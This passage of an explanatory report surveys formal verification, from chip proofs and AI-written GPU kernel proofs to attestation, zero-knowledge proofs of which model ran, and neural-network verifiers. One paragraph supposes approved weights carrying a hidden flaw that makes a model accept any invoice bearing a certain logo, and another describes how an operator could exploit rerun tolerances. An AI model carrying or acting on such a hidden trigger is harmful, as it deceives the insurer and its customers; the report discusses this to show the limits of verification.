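The method solved 180 of 194 tasks, with five hours allowed for each. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. But the tasks were variants of only ten designs, so the totals depend heavily on which designs were included. The method failed on all ten versions of a VGA display controller because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved them. The method also took minutes on a serial transmitter that the other tools verified in under a second.

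### Proving that a divider is correct

Verifying arithmetic circuits often requires a proof assistant. *Floating-point verification*, Harrison's account of his work at Intel, explains that the standard for floating-point arithmetic defines results in terms of real numbers, not strings of bits. Division, for example, normally has to return the representable number closest to the exact quotient. Solvers can verify simple adders and multipliers bit by bit, but this gets harder for division and square roots, and Harrison considers it quite impractical for functions such as sine.

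Intel's Itanium processor divided by means of repeated multiplications and additions. To find 1/b, such a method can start with an estimate y, whose error is e = 1 − by, and replace it with y′ = y + ye. The new error is

1 − by′ = (1 − by) − bye = e − (1 − e)e = e².

If the first error is 2^−8, the next three are 2^−16, 2^−32 and 2^−64. The algebra is easy, but the processor also rounds at every step, and the final answer must be the closest representable number even when the exact quotient lies almost halfway between two of them. Harrison verified many such algorithms in the proof assistant HOL Light. For square roots, he used a general argument for most inputs, isolated the possible exceptions, and checked those individually. The work also led to faster algorithms, because he noticed that a key theorem about division assumed more than it needed to.

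### What the Pentium error changed

In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly. The lookup table it used for division was missing some entries. Intel blamed an error in a script for the loss of five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which analyses the chip's circuitry, finds 16 missing entries and attributes them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Only five of them cause wrong answers. Intel at first called the problem extremely minor, but later replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million.

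Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work at Intel, say the company's focus on proving arithmetic circuits correct began with this error. Its main method is symbolic simulation, in which engineers simulate the circuit with variables in place of some zeros and ones, so that each wire carries a formula covering all input values at once. According to Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022), in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*, Intel has used this method for over twenty years on the execution engines of its Core processors, the parts that carry out instructions. For the Core i7, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, made proof the main check on the execution engine and dropped coverage-driven testing of it entirely.

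According to an Intel talk, *Chips with Confidence*, the company also formally verifies virtually all arithmetic circuits in its processors and graphics chips. It uses equivalence checking to compare successive versions of a design, bounded model checking for assertions (properties that engineers write alongside the design), and model checkers for the protocols that keep processor caches consistent. AMD and IBM use similar methods for arithmetic.

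Simulation is still the main verification method elsewhere, especially for testing whole chips as they run real software. SemiWiki's *The state of IC and ASIC functional verification* reports that 35% of chip designs used formal property checking. Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* puts the share at about half for designs with more than 10 million logic gates. A formal tool proves only the properties that someone has written down, so the article's author, whose firm sells formal verification, overstates the case in claiming that better use of the method would catch all logic bugs.

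Chips are also getting harder to finish. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of chip projects reported a first manufactured version good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells verification tools but doesn't attribute the fall to weak verification. Logic errors are still a major reason chips need new versions, but so are firmware, power and timing problems, which a proof about the logic would not cover. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of 604 participants use AI beyond pilot projects, mostly for debugging and generating tests, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated.

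### Language models that write assertions

Writing assertions is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *AssertLLM2* (2026) is an open benchmark in which models write assertions from design specifications. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) uses a formal check that two assertions are logically equivalent, because matching text would unfairly penalize assertions that mean the same thing but are written differently, such as "not (g1 and g2)" and "(not g1) or (not g2)".

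Such a check also exposes assertions that look right but are wrong. Suppose a model writes an assertion that at most one unit has a grant whenever both are requesting one. In the faulty arbiter, both grants arrive one cycle after the requests. If one unit has stopped requesting by then, the assertion doesn't catch the double grant. But the check needs a correct reference assertion.

### The matrix units of AI accelerators

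Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so accelerators have special units that multiply many pairs of numbers and add up the results. In *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Units*, Morini, Zorn and colleagues describe how Intel checks these units against a trusted reference model. Engineers change the units often to make them faster, so the proof has to be quick to repeat.

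Proofs at this scale often fail to finish. Phadke and Eranki (2025), in *Navigating Complexity to Convergence*, attribute this to the long calculation pipelines and wide exponents of multiply-add circuits, which enlarge the space the solver has to search. Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025), in *Formal that "Floats" High*, compare a floating-point design directly with a trusted reference design and divide the proof into smaller parts. *A streamlined approach to validate floating point matrix multiplication with formal* reports full proofs only for restricted cases, one of which took nine hours, and bounded proofs for the general case.

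Weingarten, Datta and Drechsler (2025) write in *ForMAt* that no sound method could efficiently verify multiply-and-accumulate units. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Intel's results, though they examined almost 200 configurations, with widths of up to several hundred bits, whereas Intel can tailor its proofs to its own designs.

Customers may not know exactly how a matrix unit rounds. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) presents algorithms that infer such details from a unit's outputs for chosen inputs.

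### When two GPU kernels count as equal

A GPU kernel is a small program that many threads run at once on an accelerator, for instance to multiply two matrices. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) AI systems increasingly write these programs. The specification is usually a short reference program in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Verifying a GPU kernel first requires defining what it means for its output to equal the reference output.

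Fast GPU kernels split long sums among threads, which changes the order of addition. Order makes no difference with exact real numbers, but it can change a floating-point result because of rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2^24 + 1) + 1 gives 2^24, because the format can't represent 2^24 + 1 and each addition rounds down to 2^24, whereas 2^24 + (1 + 1) gives 2^24 + 2. In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) observe that optimised versions therefore almost never match the reference bit for bit.

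Their tool, Volta, therefore compares the two programs over the real numbers. It runs each with symbols as inputs, looks for threads that interfere with one another, and compares the resulting formulas. One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For two scores, the simple version and the optimised version calculate

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁) and e^(x₀−M) / (e^(x₀−M) + e^(x₁−M)),

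where M is the larger score. Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so Volta accepts them as equal. Every benchmark took less than three minutes. The numbers of threads and the sizes of the data must be fixed in advance, which is common in machine learning.

A proof that the two formulas are equal over the real numbers doesn't guarantee that they give the same result in floating-point arithmetic. If both scores are 100, the correct answer is 1/2, and the optimised version returns it. The simple version returns NaN ("not a number"), because e^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number and the formula ends up dividing infinity by infinity.

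*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) also uses exact arithmetic, but it produces proofs that Lean checks. Experts first define in Lean what each GPU operation does. For each GPU kernel, the system then has to prove that no two threads conflict over the same data. This catches errors that tests can easily miss, such as a missing barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Without a barrier, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading, but the timing on a particular GPU may prevent this in every test. AI agents then divide the program into segments and prove that the segments together match the PyTorch reference.

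The open-weight model GLM 5.3 verified 10 of 12 single-operation GPU kernels, and Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five kernels that combine several operations. None of 42 deliberately damaged GPU kernels received a certificate. The method is expensive, since GLM used about 300 million input tokens on average for each kernel it verified.

LARK also verified nine of ten GPU kernels adapted from open-source projects, most of them used to run language models. It rejected the tenth because one thread could read a value while another was writing it. The reading thread discards that value, so the fault was harmless in practice. The theorems apply to the adapted versions, and nine of the ten adaptations changed the program's meaning slightly, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The GPU model has unlimited memory, so a proof does not rule out writing beyond the memory the program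 was given. No proof covers the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, which agents wrote, so people have to test and review it.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, require equality in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic instead. Claude Opus 5 wrote a function that was meant to replace negative numbers with zero and returned y unless y < 0. This is correct for real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which the function returns unchanged where the reference returns positive zero. A GPT model used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference returns NaN. The negative-zero difference would rarely matter, but dropping a NaN can hide an earlier failure.

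Opus 5 proved equality for all 30 problems and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18. Each model also had to prove, with the verifier VerCors, that the threads use memory safely, and each did so for 23. Opus 5 passed both checks on 22 problems and GPT-5.6 Terra on 11. The proofs treat functions such as the exponential as unknown but identical on both sides, though these functions may differ if the reference runs on different hardware. The proofs also fix the order of addition, which rules out many of the rearrangements that make GPU kernels fast.

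The translation into a proof assistant can also be wrong. Browne and colleagues use a fixed translator that people can inspect. They criticise an earlier system, *ProofWright* (2025), for leaving the translation to a language model, because the proof may then be about a different program from the original.

Users of fast GPU kernels most need a proven limit on the difference between the output and the exact answer. Harrison proved such limits for individual functions, but LARK's proofs do not cover rounding, which is left to tests. For the insurer, a LARK proof would rule out errors such as skipping part of a matrix. It would not guarantee that a claim gets the same assessment on two accelerators, because a tiny difference in rounding can change the next word a language model picks.

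### What a proof of a design leaves open

A factory can produce a faulty chip from a correct design, and a sound chip can develop faults with age. Manufacturers therefore test individual chips, but these tests, too, cover only a sample of each chip's possible behavior. Deliberate alterations are harder to find. If the reference design has not been tampered with, an equivalence check on the final layout can reveal a circuit added before manufacture, but not a change made in the factory or a chip swapped during delivery.

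A design can also give correct results and still leak secrets through the time it takes. Suppose a circuit compares a password with a stored one and stops at the first wrong character. Its answer is always right, but an attacker can work out from the delay how many leading characters were correct. A proof that covers only results doesn't rule this out. The specification also has to compare pairs of runs, requiring that time(x, s) = time(x, t) for every input x and any two secrets s and t. Intel had used symbolic simulation on arithmetic circuits for about two decades when Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) applied it to leaks. Their paper, *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, reports previously unknown potential leaks in a Core processor design.

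Physical tampering breaks the assumptions of the design model. In the model, the arbiter's registers always take the values in its table, but an attacker who briefly lowers the supply voltage may make a register store something else. An attacker who attaches probes to the memory connections may be able to read data directly. The insurer therefore also needs evidence from its rented accelerators about what they are running.

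## Establishing which model ran on which machine

Every theorem about the insurer's software concerns a program on an engineer's computer, but the model runs on rented accelerators in somebody else's building, and the insurer sees only the text they send back. The operator could load a smaller model, compress the weights more than agreed, or leave last month's version running, and the replies would probably still read like competent claim summaries.

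### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always has the same hash, changing one weight in a model file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Two people who each hold a 60 GB model can therefore check whether their copies match by comparing 64 characters.

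A Merkle tree extends this to parts of a file. The developer splits the weights into, say, 64 pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To show that one piece belongs to the model, the developer supplies that piece and six hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root.

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the other. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

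Suppose a customer claims for a burst pipe. When the insurer approved its model, it calculated a hash W of the weights and a hash P of the serving program and its settings. The claim then leaves this trail:

1. The server hashes the customer's documents together with the instructions to the model, which gives X.
2. The model writes a summary of the claim, and the server hashes that as well, which gives Y.
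3. The server puts W, P, X, Y, the time and the random seed into a record and signs it.

Six months later, an auditor retrieves the documents and the summary and hashes them again. If someone has swapped the repair invoice, the result differs from X. If someone has edited the record, its signature fails verification. Detecting that a whole record is missing requires a tamper-evident log. But every check still passes if the server loaded a cheaper model and wrote W in the record anyway.

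There are three main ways to close that gap.

| | Hardware attestation | Re-running a sample | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The hardware signs a hash of the software it loaded | A second party repeats some runs and compares the results | The server proves that the reply follows from the committed weights |
| Whom the insurer must trust | The chip makers and the approved software | The second party | The cryptography and the checking program |
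| Who sees secrets | Nobody outside the protected environment, if it holds | The second party sees weights and documents | The operator sees the documents, but the checker need not see the weights |
| Extra computing | A few percent if well configured | One more run per sampled claim | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original run |

### Attestation by the hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everyone else, including the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the accelerators and the links between them.

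Before the insurer sends any documents, it asks for evidence:

1. It sends a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old answer.
2. The processor returns that number with a hash of the software it loaded at launch, signed with a key that traces back to Intel. The accelerator returns a similar report that traces back to NVIDIA.
3. The insurer checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.
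4. If they match, the insurer releases the key that decrypts the documents.

The launch hash usually leaves out the weights because the program loads them later, so the program has to hash them itself and refuse any whose hash is not W. It can also create the key for signing claim records inside the protected environment and have the processor include the matching public key in its report. A record could then contain a false W only through a fault in the approved program, the hardware or the vendor's keys. An attacker who exploits a buffer overflow in the program after launch leaves the launch hash unchanged, so attestation works best for software that has also been verified.

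The protection now causes little slowdown, at least on recent hardware. Asad and Grunseid compared speeds with the protection on and off on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. Throughput fell by about 1.5% for a 229-billion-parameter model on four accelerators and by about 3% on eight. With standard software and poor settings, it fell by 30–40%. On a single accelerator, the loss arose because the protection makes the software wait for each new piece of output to be copied back before it schedules the next step. Patches and better settings cut this loss to under 1%. The encrypted command channel also adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the processor sends. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, the protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one at a time, and 1.04 times as long when it sent them in one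 bundle.

Both authors work at a firm called Confidential.ai, though they note that NVIDIA reports similar figures. They measured only speed and assumed the system was secure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports less encouraging results for the previous generation. On a single H100, replies took about 21% longer with a small model and 27–30% longer with a larger one. The two studies do not contradict each other, because this one measured delay instead of throughput and its set-up may not have been as well tuned.

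Researchers have published physical attacks on protected environments, and vendors' guarantees generally don't cover attackers who can tamper with the hardware. This matters a good deal to the insurer, because the operator it wants to check has physical access to the hardware.

### Re-running a sample

A second party can simply repeat the computation. The server hands over its signed records first, and only then does the auditor choose at random which claims to run again. If a share f of the runs used the wrong model and the auditor repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

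1 − (1 − f)^k.

If the operator cheats on 1% of claims (f = 1%) and 300 randomly chosen claims are rerun (k = 300), the chance of catching at least one false claim is about 95%. If the operator cheated on one claim in a million, 300 reruns would almost certainly miss it. Sampling therefore works well for detecting a cheaper model served to many customers, but it gives any particular customer little protection.

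The auditor needs the weights and the customers' documents, so a developer with secret weights may refuse the audit. An auditor paid to repeat work that is nearly always right is also tempted to skip it and report a match, which *VeriLLM* (2025) calls the verifier's dilemma.

### Why honest machines disagree

Even an honest rerun can give a different reply, because floating-point results depend on the order of addition. In double precision,

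(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 0.

Double-precision numbers of this size are 2 apart, so −10^16 + 1 rounds back to −10^16 and the 1 disappears.

Running a language model involves adding up enormous numbers of products. The order in which GPU kernels add them depends on the shape of the matrices, which depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. Because of rounding, a different order can give a very slightly different sum. When two words have almost the same score, that difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply then follows from that word.

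*Vosti* (2026) proposes a definition of deterministic inference for a whole serving system. Every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state must produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position. Tests that varied the batch size, the way the server split long prompts, and the reuse of earlier results found mismatches in production systems. The Vosti system, designed and verified to meet the definition, runs about as fast as those systems when most of the work is generating text.

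Engineers have also found ways to get repeatable replies from existing software. One is to rewrite the GPU kernels so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving systems vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach, but it requires writing and maintaining new kernels. LLM-42 instead generates text at normal speed, then replays the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in batches of a fixed shape, which fixes the order of addition. If the replay produces a different token, the system goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there.

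If results are bit-exact, two parties can settle a dispute by comparing outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes that independent operators check one another this way. But both parties must run the same implementation. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses two implementations whose results are each exactly repeatable but differ from each other. Its remedy applies to models with 8-bit integer weights. Integer sums are exact in any order unless they overflow. The sums must then be scaled, and if every scale is a power of two, the multiplication normally changes only the exponent and rounds nothing.

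The alternative is to accept small differences between the original run and the checker's. *TOPLOC* compresses some of the model's internal values into 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, down from 262 KB. The checker recomputes the values and tests whether they are close enough to the compressed record. In the paper's experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, raised no false alarms, and worked across different types of GPU.

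That result is strong, but it covers only the substitutions that were tried. Any tolerance also leaves room for deliberate cheating. If the checker accepts differences of up to 0.01, and the words "sudden" and "gradual" score 12.304 and 12.301, a rerun can't establish which word an honest server would have chosen. An operator who always picks the one that favours the insurer could therefore pass the check.

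### How a server can prove a run

A zero-knowledge proof lets the insurer check a run without repeating it or seeing the weights. The server publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a Merkle root, and later proves that the reply follows from those weights and the prompt.

Checking can be far cheaper than computing because random tests expose errors in large calculations. Say the server claims that

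A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8] have the product C = [19 22; 43 51],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Instead of multiplying the matrices, the checker picks a random vector, for instance r = (2, 3). It calculates Br = (28, 38), then A(Br) = (104, 236), and compares this with Cr = (104, 239). The second entries differ, so C is wrong (the 51 should be 50). For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications where the usual method of computing the product takes n³. If all arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. Proofs of inference run related tests on committed data, so the checker never handles the matrices themselves.

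Checking arithmetic modulo a prime can let a wrong answer through. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 equals 2, so a dishonest server could claim that the sum is 2. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) uses the prime p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1 and proves limits that keep both sides of every equation below p, so any equation that holds modulo p also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

Such proofs need an exact function, which ordinary floating-point inference does not provide. Solberg therefore replaces the model with an integer version that fixes every rounding step, and the server must run that version for its customers. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, the integer version's top token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) is 8.3% higher. For two Qwen3 models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics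 fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. An insurer should test the integer version on its own claims before switching.

### The largest models with proofs

Until recently, proofs took too long to generate for everyday use. *DiFR* (2025) cited a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. It also repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but newer systems prove many tokens together. The table gives one result for each of three systems.

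| Model and system | What the proof covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, zkLLM | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick (400B), FlashProve | 1,024-token request | About 9 s each, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Each system ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

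Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest language model with such a proof by late 2026. The proof was produced with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. Proving takes relatively little compute for such a large model, partly because each token uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters, but it still took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

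Buyers should check what a FlashProve proof covers. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply at about the same speed, but to accept ordinary replies it must then allow tokens that were not the model's first choice. Of 192 replies generated by conventional floating-point software, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and stopping point, and handles up to 16,384 tokens, a length that took 398 seconds.

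The two systems also differ in what they reveal. FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable only for open-weight models. Neither system hides the prompt from the operator.

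Anthropic's team proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound, and the release includes a slow checker with its own Lean proof. The fast C++ checker that people would normally use has no such proof, though it agreed with the slow one on every test. Help Net Security notes that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

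Other projects are less far along or harder to assess. Attestable, a company, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says Attestable labels its results as alpha. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which aims at commercial services, shows proofs of full replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with well under a billion parameters.

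Checking only part of a run takes less work than checking all of it. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs by hashes, so that the output of one layer must be the input of the next. An auditor who is short of time can check only some of the layers, but a server that guesses which layers will be checked can cheat in the others. Wang measured complete layers only at a small fraction of the size of real models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled layer proofs to models as large as Llama-2-70B, though its results at that size come from a single run.

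Attestation is the only method cheap enough for the insurer to apply to every claim. Since it cannot rule out tampering by the operator, the insurer should also re-run a random sample of claims on its own machine. The insurer can afford a proof for the occasional disputed claim, as Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But it has to plan for proofs from the start, because a system that covers only the integer version of a model cannot prove a floating-point run afterwards.

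### Identity and safety

An auditor who knows which model is running can tell whether earlier test results still apply to it. *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out identifying the running model as a use that seems feasible with current methods and commercially valuable. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* points out that this depends on developers' cooperation, since each would have to publish a fingerprint of every model. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

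None of these methods shows that the identified model is safe. If the approved weights contain a hidden flaw that makes the model accept any invoice with a certain logo, the hash W still identifies those weights, and a zero-knowledge proof still confirms that the server ran them correctly. A model that accepts a forged invoice will also accept it inside a protected environment. If the earlier tests were poor, a certificate of identity confirms only that the customer is getting the poorly tested model.

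### Models that prove their answers

It would be better still to have evidence that a particular answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to convince a fixed checking program, the verifier V, of each answer it gives. V receives a question x and an answer y, puts further queries to the model, and accepts or rejects. V has to meet two conditions:

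- Completeness: there is an honest prover that always convinces V of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, however powerful, V accepts with probability at most s.

A model is β-self-proving if V accepts its answer with probability at least β, averaged over a stated distribution of questions. V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so the model is correct with probability at least β − s. With a β of 96%, the user would lack a proven answer up to 4% of the time, but she would know which answers were unproven, whereas with an ordinary accuracy of 96% she couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

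Amit and colleagues tried the idea on greatest common divisors, which have a short certificate. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and also outputs the integers −1 and 3. V checks that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that 48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer like 3 has no certificate, because 48a + 18b is a multiple of 6 for all integers a and b.

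The model can learn from exchanges that V accepted, or by trial and error with V's acceptance as the reward. According to PaperNotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a small model proved 96% of answers after training on annotated examples.

People have to write V, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes, and they can do so only for questions with an exact definition of a correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the case where a person does the checking instead, and has to allow for that person's mistakes. The insurer can write a verifier for the arithmetic of a settlement, such as whether the accepted invoices minus the customer's excess come to £2,350, but not for whether the pipe burst suddenly. Where the insurer has a verifier, it doesn't need to know which model produced the answer or on whose machine, because the soundness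 condition covers every prover.

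## Proving properties of the neural network itself

A proof that a GPU kernel multiplies matrices correctly holds for any weights, including those of a model that has learned to approve every forged invoice. An engineer wrote the kernel to meet a specification, but training produced the weights, and nobody wrote down in advance the function they compute.

To prove something about that function, a verifier treats the network as one long formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear steps. As with program code, this exact description is already available. The difficulties are calculating with such a large formula and stating what the network should do.

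### Local robustness

Suppose the insurer also uses a small network to sort photographs into "water damage" and "other". Let x₀ be a photograph, stored as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1. The network f gives each label a score, and c is the label with the highest score for x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀, for a distance ε, if

for every x with |x[i] − x₀[i]| ≤ ε at every position i: f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j.

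This means that the label stays the same if each value changes by at most ε. With ε = 1/255, each value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A network can satisfy this robustness property and still label images wrongly. For example, a network that answers "water damage" to every photograph is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Each proof also covers only the images within the permitted distance of one photograph. The next customer's photograph needs its own proof, and a picture taken from a slightly different angle will usually lie outside that distance.

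### Interval bounds and branch-and-bound

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0.4 and 0.6. ReLU, a common nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ − h₂,

and the verifier has to prove that the output always exceeds 0.7.

Interval arithmetic carries the smallest and largest possible values through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.8, 1.2], and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.2]. The output therefore lies in [0.8 − 0.2, 1.2 − 0] = [0.6, 1.2]. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The lower bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, but no input produces both, because h₁ is smallest only when x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where h₂ is 0.

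The verifier can recover the lost connection by splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2].
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, and the output is x₁ + x₂, which also lies in [0.8, 1.2].

The output is at least 0.8 in both cases, which proves the property. The split helps because it removes the ReLU, so the verifier can simplify the formula before it calculates the bounds.

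A branch-and-bound verifier calculates bounds for the whole input region. If they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the region or fixes the sign of one ReLU's input, then tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved every part or found an actual input that violates the property. For instance, if the required output were 0.85, the input (0.4, 0.4) would be a counterexample.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed. To get them, leading tools replace each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Here h₂ is never more than 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, so the output is at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1. This expression is never below 0.7, which improves on the bound of 0.6 without any split but narrowly fails to prove the property, because the output must be more than 0.7.

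Each split can double the work, just as each extra register bit can double the number of states in a chip design. No method is likely to avoid this for every network. One set of test problems, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, encodes logical formulas as small ReLU networks, so that a verifier has to solve the formula to decide whether the property holds. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also be fast on a class of logic problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

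### What verifiers solved in the 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counted eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results and lists thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or about 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

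The overall share slightly overstates the field's performance, because nearly a third of the problems concern one family of tiny sentence classifiers, and the winner solved all of those. Without them, the winner's share is about 91%. The table shows how much the results vary.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | One label throughout a box of sentence encodings | 20 s | 100% |
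| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys safety rules over ranges of flight states | 116 s | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives changes of 1/255 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes | 100 s | 80% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all | 20 min on average | 100% |

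The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow very few pixels to change, which leaves the verifier a small region to cover. The organisers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems had also removed the cases that a simple method could prove, so the tools would do better on images chosen at random.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, one network trained for provable robustness to changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A similar network trained for changes of 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on these images but provides no guarantee of robustness.

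Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. A false "proved" is hard to catch because another tool must find a valid counterexample to expose it. The tool ACT reported solving all 200 transformer problems, while the winner solved 123. ACT's score needs confirmation, because it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere and the transformer set, which leaves out cases with easily found counterexamples, may not expose an unsound tool. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would not have to trust the verifier itself.

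AI has already changed how people build these tools. Vibecheck, which came second and had no wrong answers, was built in two months with Claude Code. An independently checkable proof would be especially useful for a verifier written this way.

Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, as Volta does for GPU kernels. If the proved margin between two labels is only 0.000001, rounding on a particular accelerator could reverse them. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules for checking counterexamples this year, but they acknowledge that no rule settles such borderline cases for every implementation. A buyer should ask whether a proof accounts for rounding and, if not, how large the margin is.

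### The distance to a language model

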